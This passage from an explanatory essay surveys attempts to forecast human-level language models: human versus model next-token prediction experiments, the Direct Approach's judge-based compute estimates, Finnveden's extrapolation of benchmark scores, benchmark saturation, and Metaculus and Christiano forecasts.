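In the first of two experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, a guessing game, people named the next token correctly 29 percent of the time and GPT-3 did so 56 percent of the time. The researchers recruited the players from a Facebook group and from the staff and advisers of their own lab, Redwood Research, and paid them $30 an hour. After each guess, the website revealed the true token. The human score is close to that in an earlier study by Goldstein and others, which used a podcast transcript. In that study, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time and GPT-2 was right 36 percent of the time.

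A single guess shows only which token a person thinks is most likely, but perplexity depends on the probability the person would give to the true token. In the second experiment, 54 people therefore compared pairs of tokens. Each player saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next one, the true token and a token generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that the first candidate was the true one. An answer of 80 percent means the player considers the first candidate four times as likely as the second.

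Enough of these ratios give a probability. Suppose that only "tea", "coffee" and "water" could come next and that the true word is "tea". A player considers coffee twice as likely as tea, and water equally likely. The ratios to tea are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, so the player gives tea a probability of one quarter. In general, if r(x, y) is how many times likelier a person considers token x than the true token y, the probability of y is

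h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. That would take 50,000 questions per passage, but nearly all of the sum comes from a few likely tokens. The researchers therefore used importance sampling. They had GPT-2 small draw about ten candidates per passage, divided each ratio by the probability with which the model draws that token, and took the average. The division corrects for likely tokens coming up more often. If GPT-2 small draws coffee half the time, and tea and water a quarter of the time each, then every draw gives 4, the correct total. The further the model's probabilities are from the player's, the more the draws vary and the more of them the method needs.

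By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than every model compared, even the smallest, which had 14 million parameters. The result held when the researchers left out random halves of the players, and when they kept only the 84 of the 120 passages in which the true token was a whole word.

The size of the gap is much less certain. With so few draws, the method tends to miss rare tokens that would add a lot to the sum, so it makes everyone's perplexity look lower than it is. In a trial run with about 40 draws per passage, the estimate was up to half a bit too low. Other weaknesses make people look worse than they are. The method assumes that all players share the same probabilities, it penalizes anyone who is bad at stating them, and some players found the scoring rule confusing. The rule had to be unusual because players knew that a model had produced one of the candidates. Under an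 ordinary rule, someone who thought the model's choices were as good as real text would have answered 50 percent every time. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high but do not claim a precise value.

### Was the contest fair?

People do not read or write in tokens, but the website accepted only tokens as entries. The researchers excluded the 6.3 percent of questions whose answers players could not enter, such as line breaks. The 2024 journal version added a recount on whole words, which covered 62 percent of the tokens and narrowed the gap. The researchers could not tell how much of the narrowing was due to tokens, because limiting the recount to whole words also removed many rare names, and models know far more of those than people do.

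The players also had little practice, whereas the people who lose to a Go program have often trained for years. The seven who practised for about five hours scored between 26 and 32 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small, or even a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but they think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. This leaves some doubt about whether the smallest models would beat well-practised people, but little about the larger versions of GPT-2, which appeared the year before GPT-3.

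A third objection, raised when the researchers first posted their results online, is that the brain may predict words better than a person can report. A model receives text directly and outputs probabilities, while a player has to look at a screen, consciously choose a word and type it.

Reading speed avoids this problem because people read predictable words faster, without having to guess anything. Researchers can therefore check whether the words a model predicts well are the ones people read quickly. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that in earlier studies, the better a model predicted the next word, the better its probabilities explained how long people spent on each word. From about 2022, studies with larger models found the opposite. Words are more predictable to the newer models than to readers, and the mismatch grows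 as the models' predictions improve. It appears both when people press a key to reveal each word and when cameras track their eyes. Earlier work by Oh and Schuler found that models matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, less than 1 percent of what GPT-3 received.

Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to memory. A model has probably retained the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many readers never knew or have forgotten. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep all of the current text available. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. The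 evidence for both explanations is still mostly correlational, and reading times reflect more than prediction. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to argue that people predict text as well as the models do and that only the typing holds them back.

Readers and models also differ in how they handle confusion, so a model can predict text better than people do without predicting how people read it. *The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion* misleads most readers until they reach "was". *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, from the US National Science Foundation, describes research in which people were about 92 percent more likely to look back from the confusing word in such sentences, while the models predicted an increase of at most 8 percent. People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, and the models predicted at most 29.

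### Why a better predictor can be a worse writer

The loss is an average over tokens, so a comma counts as much as the word "not", but people judging a text care much more about some tokens than others. Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 bits lower than a person's on each of 990 routine tokens in an article, and 3 bits higher on each of the ten tokens that carry its argument. The model is 49.5 bits ahead on the first group and 30 behind on the second, so it is the better predictor overall, although it is much worse at following the argument. The same can happen in a calculation, where one wrong digit among hundreds of well-predicted words makes the answer wrong.

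Another reason is that the loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, but when a model writes, the tokens it picks become part of the text. A model could be perfect except that it always gives 1 percent of its probability to tokens that no person would use at that point. This would raise its loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, which would hardly show on a graph. But when the model wrote 500 tokens, it would pick about five absurd ones on average, and fewer than one such text in a hundred would contain none.

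Barnett objected to calling models superhuman at language just because they predict text better than people do. By analogy, a tennis robot that learns by imitating players reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, even if it could predict their next muscle movement better than anyone long before that.

### How much text would give a model away?

Barnett's trend lines had aimed at the entropy of English, which under later scaling laws is a floor that a model can approach but never reach. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett concluded that human-level performance must lie slightly above this floor, and asked how close was close enough. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.) *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), written for the research institute Epoch, sets out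 Barnett's answer, called the Direct Approach. It proposes that a model is close enough when an expert would need a very long text to tell its writing from a person's.

The mathematics starts by splitting the loss in two. If p stands for the probabilities with which people write each token and q for the model's, then

loss = entropy of p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second, the reducible loss, is the part that comes from the model's mistakes. (It is also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

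Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both p and q, and reads a text one token at a time. If a token is twice as likely from a person as from the model, the judge's odds that a person wrote the text double. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each token adds ln(p/q) to the judge's evidence. When a person did write the text, the average addition per token is Σ p ln(p/q), which is exactly the reducible loss. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be sure with probability γ therefore needs about

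K = ln(γ / (1 − γ)) / reducible loss

tokens. The coin that lands heads nine times in ten works the same way. For someone who believes it to be fair, the reducible loss is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits per toss. Being 99 percent sure takes log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits of evidence, and the coin gives itself away after 12 or 13 tosses.

For language models, Barnett and Besiroglu took the reducible loss from the Chinchilla law, a 2022 formula for loss in terms of parameters N and training tokens D. With its original constants, it is

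L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.06 nats and the third is 0.25, so the reducible loss is about 0.31 nats per token. An ideal judge would need ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence to tell GPT-3's text from a person's with 99 percent confidence. At 0.31 nats per token, that takes about 15 tokens, or around ten words.

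Real judges are much less accurate. When people read news articles of about 500 words, they correctly judged whether GPT-3 had written them 52 percent of the time. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the judge's evidence by a "slowdown factor". They had no measurements of it, so colleagues at Epoch guessed, and the median guess was 53. With that factor, a judge would need nearly 800 tokens to identify GPT-3.

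The news-article test suggests a far higher slowdown factor for ordinary readers. An ideal judge would collect over 220 nats of evidence from 500 words. A reader who ends up 52 percent sure has used 0.08 nats, which implies a slowdown of nearly 3,000. Barnett and Besiroglu had trained experts in mind, who should do better, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the factor depends on the choice of judge.

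### From a length of text to a date

The reducible loss falls slowly with compute, so the length of convincing text grows slowly too. If a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, ten times the compute makes that length only about 1.4 times greater. Ten times the length takes roughly three million times the compute. Small changes in the assumed judge therefore have enormous effects. Epoch chose the scientific paper as its target, at about 5,600 tokens on average, because it expected AI that could automate science to be transformative. For a judge who stops at 90 percent certainty, the original Chinchilla constants give the following requirements:

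| Slowdown factor | Its place in Epoch's guesses | Tokens an ideal judge would need | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 15th percentile | 569 | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| 53.1 | median | 105 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 290 | 85th percentile | 19 | 8 × 10²⁵ |

The middle figure is about 15 million times GPT-3's training compute. The other two are almost ten orders of magnitude apart, although they differ only in how alert the judge is.

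Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turned such requirements into dates. It projected spending on the largest training run, starting from $61 million in 2023, along with how much computation a dollar would buy and how far better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. It also lowered the requirements, because a model might automate science without writing exactly as people do. The adjustment kept five sevenths of the orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ operations and the original requirement, so 10³² became 10³⁰. The forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2029 and 90 percent by 2084.

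Epoch AI presented these dates as the output of an extrapolation, not as its staff's considered view, and Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the method would prove useless for forecasting. The event being forecast also goes well beyond what most people would mean by human-level language. A model could translate, edit and answer letters as well as a professional long before it could write an entire paper that could pass for a scientist's.

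In *Now THIS is forecasting*, the research group Convergence Analysis tested how the forecast responded to other inputs. The group gives the original median as 2033, perhaps because Epoch AI revised its model several times. Assuming that judges were only two to five times slower than ideal moved the median to 2076, and requiring about ten times as much convincing text moved it to 2057. The group considered none of these values wildly implausible.

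### Is the floor a human level?

The calculation needs the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to models whose losses are all above it. In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), written for Epoch, the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant but pointed out that such a curve is flexible, with four adjustable constants besides the irreducible loss. When Epoch refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024, the estimated irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. The formula still gives GPT-3 a total loss of about 2 nats, but less of it is now reducible, so an ideal judge needs roughly 25 tokens instead of 15. Convergence Analysis ran a version of Epoch's model with both sets of constants, and the change moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

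The floor also applies only to a particular collection of text. OpenAI's formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73 nats on its test text, but subtracting the Chinchilla floor from that would be meaningless, because the two figures come from different data. (The subtraction would leave 0.04 nats, and the judge would need 115 tokens.) A law fitted to web pages may not hold for scientific papers. One commenter on Barnett's proposal wondered whether a model that had already trained on every available paper might keep lowering its loss by training on other text without getting better at science. Another argued that the floor is only the limit for one model design and training method. Barnett agreed that a short context, for example, would keep a model from reaching the true entropy of language, but thought that a sufficiently flexible design would come close.

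The reducible loss is the rate at which a judge gathers evidence only when a person wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the rate is Σ q ln(q/p), which the Chinchilla law does not give. For the model that picks an absurd token 1 percent of the time, a judge would need about 460 tokens of human text to be 99 percent sure who wrote it. With the model's text, the judge would be certain at the first absurd token, which comes after 100 tokens on average. Sempere made a similar point about models whose output is nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious flaw, like the malformed hands in some AI images. Sempere also doubted that people are simply slower than an ideal judge, since they could notice their slowness and correct for it, and thought they were more likely to misread some of the evidence.

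Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert must be as competent as one. This is plausible if the judge is ideal and could use any weakness to spot the model. The assumption is less safe if the judge is 53 times slower than the ideal one and may overlook the mistake that makes a paper wrong. No judge can tell from the text alone whether somebody carried out an experiment. Barnett acknowledged that writing papers was a simplification of doing research, and assumed that good papers would normally come from good research.

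But the test is also too strict, because no person could pass it. The probabilities p describe everybody who contributed to the data, from lawyers to teenagers reviewing phones. The ideal judge would soon detect a person trying to imitate them all, and the high perplexity of the players in the guessing experiments suggests that the judge would need very little text. To reach zero reducible loss, a model would have to reproduce the writing habits of a whole population, which is different from writing as well as one of its members. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the compute requirement as an upper limit, since a model can be competent and still easy to recognise, like a Go program that beats professionals with moves none of them would play.

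## What did extrapolating test scores predict?

Benchmarks measure how many answers are correct, not whether the writing could pass for a person's, and many include a human score for comparison. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) estimated how much more compute a model like GPT-3 would need to score close to the maximum on such tests. Finnveden used results from Brown and colleagues, who had tested eight models of different sizes on dozens of benchmarks, to estimate how low the loss would have to be for near-maximum scores. Finnveden then used a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

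### Why loss and not size

Brown and colleagues plotted scores against the number of parameters. Extending that graph underestimates the scores of larger models, because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, this was far more text than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore scored higher than they would have in a well-planned training run, which would have used less compute, so the line through the points is too flat.

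Finnveden instead plotted scores against each model's loss on text it had not trained on. This assumes that two models with the same loss will score about equally well, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is large and trained on little. He expected exceptions on single tests to average out. He used the logarithm of the loss because power laws connect the loss to parameters, data and compute, which makes it easy to convert the axis between these quantities.

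Raw scores on different tests are not comparable. Guessing gets half the answers right when there are two options and almost none in a trivia quiz. Finnveden therefore put every score on a scale from chance to the best possible result:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about five points above it. For example, if people score 90 on a two-option test, where random guessing scores 50, the maximum is 95. A model that scores 77 then has a normalised score of 27/45, or 60 percent. For translation he had no good figure and guessed the maximum.

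He grouped the tests into the 11 categories of the GPT-3 paper, such as translation, trivia questions, reading comprehension and common sense, and gave each category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had ten tests, while the average category had about four and a half. Averaging the individual tests directly would have given arithmetic so much weight that the overall curve would have turned sharply upwards at the end. But equal weights are arbitrary too, since the eight tasks of SuperGLUE together counted as much as one set of SAT analogies.

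### Lines and S-curves

Scores in most categories improved at similar rates, and their lines looked nearly straight on Finnveden's graph. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, where scores improved only for the largest models.

No score can follow a straight line past 100 percent. Finnveden expected an S-curve, with scores near chance at first, then a fast rise, then a slow approach to the maximum. In terms of compute C, the standard S-curve for a normalised score s is

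s / (1 − s) = (C / C₅₀)^k

where C₅₀ is the compute that gives a score of 50 percent and k sets the steepness. Suppose k is such that ten times the compute doubles the left-hand side. A model at 50 percent then goes to 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 percent with each tenfold increase. A straight line through the first two of these points would reach 100 percent after only three increases.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, because a few noisy points can't show in advance where a curve will flatten. He thought the straight lines were probably too optimistic above 90 percent, and preferred the S-curves as a middle guess. But he suspected the S-curves were too slow, since they start to bend at 50 percent and the data still looked straight. He left the three exceptional categories out of the straight-line fits, and only ANLI out of the S-curves.

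### From loss to dollars

Kaplan and colleagues had published two laws that could be used to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss. The first gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, assuming unlimited text. The second gives the loss of a model with N parameters that has learned all it can from D tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model needs at least about 6ND operations to read every token once. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the two laws contradict each other, because the first implies that a given loss takes less compute than this minimum.

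Finnveden therefore used the second law and assumed a single pass through the text. The cheapest way to reach a loss of L nats per token is then

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

Multiplying the two shows that compute grows as 1/L^22.9. Lowering the loss by 10 percent takes about 11 times the compute, compared with about 8 times under the first law. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 26 percent, and a millionfold increase by 45 percent.

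Finnveden assumed 2020 prices at which $1 billion would buy almost 800 times GPT-3's compute. He thought near-top scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough, but thought 10,000 times might be. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

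He then estimated that better methods, allowing for possible shortages of text, might cut the cost by a factor of ten, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware might cut it by another factor of ten over the next five to ten years. Near-top scores would then become affordable between about 2025 and 2030, at $1 billion to $10 billion.

The hardware estimate was uncertain. Over the previous 40 to 50 years, the price of computation had fallen tenfold every three or four years, but only once in the last 12 years. Finnveden drew on a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, who expected a tenfold fall every eight or nine years. At that rate, the price would fall tenfold by 2028 or 2029, near the end of Finnveden's window.

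The supply of text was another possible limit. Under the scaling law Finnveden used, a millionfold increase in compute over GPT-3 requires about 350 times as many tokens, which raises the total from 300 billion to around 100 trillion. He estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over one trillion, and that the 40 million titles in Google Books might add 4 trillion words. He thought developers could get at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl contained. Going beyond that with poorer sources might make training up to ten times more expensive.

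### What would such a model be able to do?

Finnveden thought developers could easily adapt a model with near-top scores to customer service, telemarketing, booking appointments and routine email. He thought it could also do much of a research assistant's work, such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing simple code, though putting it to use might still take years. He expected reading or writing a word to cost less than one cent if better hardware and methods made models at least ten times cheaper to run. Freelance writers charged 3 to 30 cents a word.

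Finnveden did not expect the model to automate most of the economy. His best guess was that it would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. None of the tests comes near the limits of human ability. In one question from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to work out who had less time to get ready for school. A perfect score on such questions is not direct evidence that a model can make long-term plans, understand a particular person deeply or come up with new scientific ideas.

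His target also required one model to reach human scores on nearly all the tests, with at most 100 examples of each in its prompt. He would not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned system that matched people on any single test, because such a system can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A model given at most 100 examples has little chance to learn a test's quirks, and one that succeeded would probably be able to do many other tasks too.

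### Is a human score the same as human ability?

In a comment on the essay, a researcher in natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language) objected that matching the human score on a test like SuperGLUE is much easier than being equivalent to a person. The workers who answer the questions see isolated sentences, with no purpose or context to settle doubtful cases, so they often disagree about what the sentences mean. The human score partly reflects this disagreement. Once models reach that score, which the researcher called a noise ceiling, the test can no longer show which model is better.

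Suppose 80 of 100 test questions have one clear answer. The other 20 have two defensible answers, but the answer key accepts only one. A careful person gets all the clear questions right and about half of the doubtful ones, and scores 90. A model could miss eight of the clear questions but match the key on 18 of the doubtful ones, because it has picked up the habits of the people who wrote the key. It would also score 90, despite making mistakes that no careful person would make.

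The researcher pointed to tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where studies had found that people often disagree. Fine-tuned models had probably reached the noise ceiling on two large collections of such questions. Contrast sets, in which a small change to a question changes the right answer, would be a better measure. So would searching for questions that people agree on and the model gets wrong. ANLI collected its questions in roughly this way, and GPT-3's results on it were among its worst. Even so, the test was a mild one for GPT-3, because the questions were chosen to catch other models' mistakes.

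The researcher also doubted that test scores could predict automation. In most of the tests, a model only has to pick an answer, whereas a journalist decides what is news, finds sources, judges whether to trust them and takes responsibility for the article. A customer service agent looks up information in the company's software and takes the right action there. Building a system that can do this reliably requires a lot of ordinary software and knowledge of the business, however good the model is.

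Finnveden replied that people and machines have different strengths, so a machine will be far better than people at most things long before it beats them at everything. He was more interested in when machines would surpass people at most tasks. Computers beat the best chess players in the 1990s, but people working with computers could still do better than computers alone. Anyone who required computers to win in every situation would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late. Similarly, a long enough search for questions a model gets wrong might turn up only questions that rarely occur in practice.

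He also thought that many uses could tolerate an error rate of 0.1 to 1 percent. At a rate of 0.3 percent, someone who orders something every day would get a wrong order about once a year. Because benchmark authors select difficult questions, he expected a score of 90 percent on most of the tests to mean at least 99 percent accuracy in ordinary use. The researcher disagreed, and had seen models that scored well on a test fail on easy sentences within five minutes of informal use.

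SuperGLUE supports the researcher's main point, because the fine-tuned model that had passed its human baseline by early 2021 could not substitute for a person at language work. Finnveden's requirement that a model score well on many tests after seeing few examples partly answers this point, since habits learned from one test's answers are of little use on another. But showing the model fewer examples does not make a noisy test less noisy. The two were closer on automation than they first appeared, since Finnveden agreed that even a million times GPT-3's compute would not produce a model that could replace journalists, managers or engineers.

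### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden compared his curves with newer models in two follow-ups. The first, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022), added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Google had not published the model's loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the parameter and token counts. The second follow-up, in 2023, added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. He later collected the original essay and both follow-ups in a series, also called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023).

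| Model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading comprehension | Filling gaps and completing texts, pronoun puzzles, question answering |
| GPT-4 | ARC (school science questions) | HellaSwag (likely endings) | WinoGrande (pronouns and common sense), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

For both models, the average was on the trend. PaLM-2 showed much the same pattern as PaLM. PaLM-2's place on the graph was less certain, because the only figures for its size and training text came from a leak, and Google reported its scores with one example per test instead of several. It was slightly above the trend at the low end of Finnveden's range for its compute, and slightly below at the high end.

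These results support the forecast less strongly than they seem to. The average depends on how much weight each test gets, and misses in opposite directions cancel out. OpenAI reported GPT-4 results for few of the benchmarks Finnveden had used, so the GPT-4 average covers only four tests, all of them nearly solved. The results also depend on his guesses about the maximum scores. If he set the maximum for WinoGrande too high, for example, GPT-4 would appear to lag even if it had reached the test's real limit.

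Finnveden pointed out that it was slightly disappointing for PaLM to be only on trend. The curves showed what 2020 methods would achieve with more compute, so two years of better methods should have put PaLM above them. He had also expected more from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute, so the checks covered fewer than two of the three to six orders of magnitude in the forecast.

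By then the Chinchilla law had also replaced the scaling law that the forecast relied on. Developers who follow it use more text for each parameter and get a lower loss from the same compute, which brought forward any forecast based on test scores. But it pushed back the forecast from Cotra's model, which uses the size of the human brain to estimate how many parameters a model needs, because each parameter now required more training text. When Finnveden put the new law into his own copy of Cotra's model, the median compute requirement rose by about two and a half orders of magnitude.

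In 2023, Finnveden redrew the curves using the Chinchilla scaling law. From the version with GPT-3 and PaLM, he judged that an average score of 90 percent was about one order of magnitude away and 95 percent about three. Counted from GPT-4, those scores are nearly three and nearly five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, slightly less than he originally forecast.

### How predictable are test scores?

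Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the general method on more data, using 36 models of 11 designs that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. Like Finnveden, it used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss and fitted S-curves to the scores, which came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a large set of varied tasks. It fitted the curves without the best models' results, then checked how well they predicted those results.

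Predictions of a benchmark's overall score were off by 6 percentage points on average when the curve was extended one order of magnitude, and by more when it was extended further. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10 percent for more than half of them, but some predictions were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs models that have already made some progress on a test. If all of them still score near chance, it is hard to tell from their scores when a steep rise will begin.

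An error of 6 points matters little in the steep middle of the curve. Near the top, 6 points is more than the step from 90 to 95 percent, which Finnveden thought would take 100 times as much compute. Finnveden forecast when a model would get close to the maximum, which is therefore harder to predict than a model's score.

Epoch AI put human-level performance on BIG-Bench at 80 percent and expected models to pass it at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, only about three times its estimate for GPT-4. It gave a roughly 90 percent chance that they would pass it by 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

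A commenter on Finnveden's 2023 update objected to the curves themselves. S-curves, the commenter wrote, do not extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately, and forecasters should use the formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) instead. On logarithmic axes, a broken scaling law consists of several nearly straight stretches joined by smooth bends, instead of a single straight line. With one bend, the error rate y at scale x is

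y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the error that remains at any scale, d is where the curve bends and f is how gradual the bend is. Far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the error above a falls as x^(−c₀). Far above d, that error falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). The formula can therefore describe progress that speeds up or slows down after the bend.

In an S-curve, the score rises from chance as the k-th power of compute, and the remaining error near the maximum shrinks as the same power. Fitting Finnveden's S-curve to weak models therefore also determines how quickly it predicts strong models will approach the maximum. The actual rates may differ, because a model may need one kind of learning to understand what a test requires and another to get the hardest questions right.

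Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others on 20 language tasks. Their formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 75 percent of the tasks, and the next best formula did so on 10 percent. Finnveden's S-curve was not among the four, so the result does not directly show how much worse it would have done.

A more flexible formula also needs more data. With a single bend, the formula has six constants, and the GPT-3 paper has results for only eight models. The formula can't predict a sharp bend in advance, either. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the bend came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only when they included results from models trained on at least 720. Finnveden thought his data points were too noisy for the method and suggested, as a practical compromise, fitting a separate power law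 to the scores above 50 percent. That would discard most of the early results and leave the forecast dependent on very few models.

Neither approach gives much information about how uncertain its forecasts are. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best estimate. The range of curves that fit the same points would be more useful to a forecaster, because curves that match on past models can differ by orders of magnitude in when they predict scores will reach 95 percent.

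### Do these tests still separate models?

By 2022, Finnveden expected newer and harder tests such as MMLU and BIG-Bench to be more informative than the ones in his forecast, many of which were close to solved. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks to see which still distinguish the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are near the highest level observed and too close together to tell apart reliably. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60.

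Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the statistical noise in the scores:

index = exp(−(gap / noise)²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Saturation counts as high from 0.7. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model gets 95 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 93 percent. Calculated for 100 questions, the noise is 3.4 points and the index is 0.70, just enough to count as high. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the noise would be 0.34 points and the index practically zero.

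The figure of 29 depends heavily on this choice. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five classes. But the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the comparison between benchmarks is more reliable than the count.

All the tests in the GPT-3 paper are now more than six years old. Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5 percent of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those from the past two years. The difference is not statistically significant, and the high figure for new benchmarks is perhaps more striking. The share of GPT-3 tests that are saturated may be higher than 54.5 percent, because the study mostly chose benchmarks that had appeared in at least five developers' reports since 2022 and had reasonably current results, which favours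 tests that developers still found useful.

Some older benchmarks were still unsaturated, including BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Tests that had more questions or were written by experts tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

The index does not use human scores, so saturation is not the same as reaching human level. Models that have all passed the human baseline may still differ measurably from one another. Scores clustered near the top can mean that the models have mastered the task or that the remaining questions are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions and test questions that had leaked into training data. Those 40 were 51.5 months old on average,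 compared with 30.9 months for the others.

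## What did forecasters and researchers expect?

Forecasters who extended trends still had to guess at the human level, the price of computation or the shape of a curve. Others named a date from their own judgement, without calculating it. Forecasters who use judgement can consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as how much investors will spend or how soon somebody will find a better method, but their forecasts are harder to check, especially when they don't say what would count as success.

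### A date from 36 forecasters

Metaculus combines the probabilities that its users assign to possible dates. On 24 September 2021, a question opened there on when tests would first show a language model writing at roughly human level. It was probably one of a few questions Barnett had offered to test the trend lines in *Forecasting progress in language models*. The 36 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of such a model by 5 May 2023, 50 percent by 5 June 2024 and 75 percent by 10 February 2027. The median is close to Barnett's conclusion of the mid-2020s, but this agreement adds little independent support if the forecasters had read the essay.

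The standard in the title is the quality of the model's output. Skill at predicting text would have been a poor standard, since Shlegeris and colleagues later found that even small, older models are better at it than people. The title alone doesn't specify how long the text should be or who should judge it.

By June 2026, the median forecast for what is apparently the same Metaculus question, now called *Development of Human-Level Language Models*, had moved back to 18 February 2024, with 37 forecasters. The question appears without a result in a list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?*, and its result is scheduled for 1 January 2100. Taken literally, a median more than two years in the past means the forecasters think such a model probably exists already. But many of them may have entered a date years ago and never updated it.

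The older question gives a small sample of how well people on the site had predicted progress in language modeling. Its 33 forecasters expected the record perplexity on the Penn Treebank in 2019 to be 39.6, but it was 50.1, so they were too optimistic by about a third of a bit per word.

### Christiano's short-horizon tasks

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, made a more detailed forecast in late 2021, in a public exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expected larger models to reach human-level behaviour on "short-horizon" tasks over the next 10 to 20 years.

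The horizon is the amount of work a model must do before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better. For predicting text, it is a single token, because the true next token is available immediately. For an email it might be a few hundred tokens, and for a research project it might be months. Longer horizons make training more expensive because the model has to process more text. If a model needs a billion separate judgements to learn a task, it needs a billion tokens when each judgement takes one token, but 10¹⁵ when each takes a million-token project. That is over 3,000 times as much text as GPT-3 trained on.

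Christiano expected developers to avoid most of this cost by training models to imitate people over short stretches, then adjusting the models with much less feedback on longer work. Imitation provides a training signal at every token, even when the whole job takes months. He also predicted that companies would collect much larger records of human behaviour as those records became more commercially valuable.

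He thought the necessary models would have between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ parameters, which he described as within two orders of magnitude of the human brain in either direction. The smallest would be about six times the size of GPT-3 and the largest about 57,000 times. The range is even wider in compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, published the following year, a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with N parameters then takes about 120N² operations to train. The smallest model would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly six times the estimate for GPT-4, and the largest would need 100 million times as many.

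Yudkowsky complained that somebody can always draw a straight line through events once they have happened, and wanted predictions recorded in advance. Christiano replied that forecasts are easiest to compare when both sides give probabilities. For instance, one person might give each of five independent, surprising events a 5 percent chance, and another might give each 20 percent. The first person's forecast then implies a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that none of them happens, and the second's implies 33 percent (0.8⁵). If none happens, the result favours the first person by a factor of 2.4.

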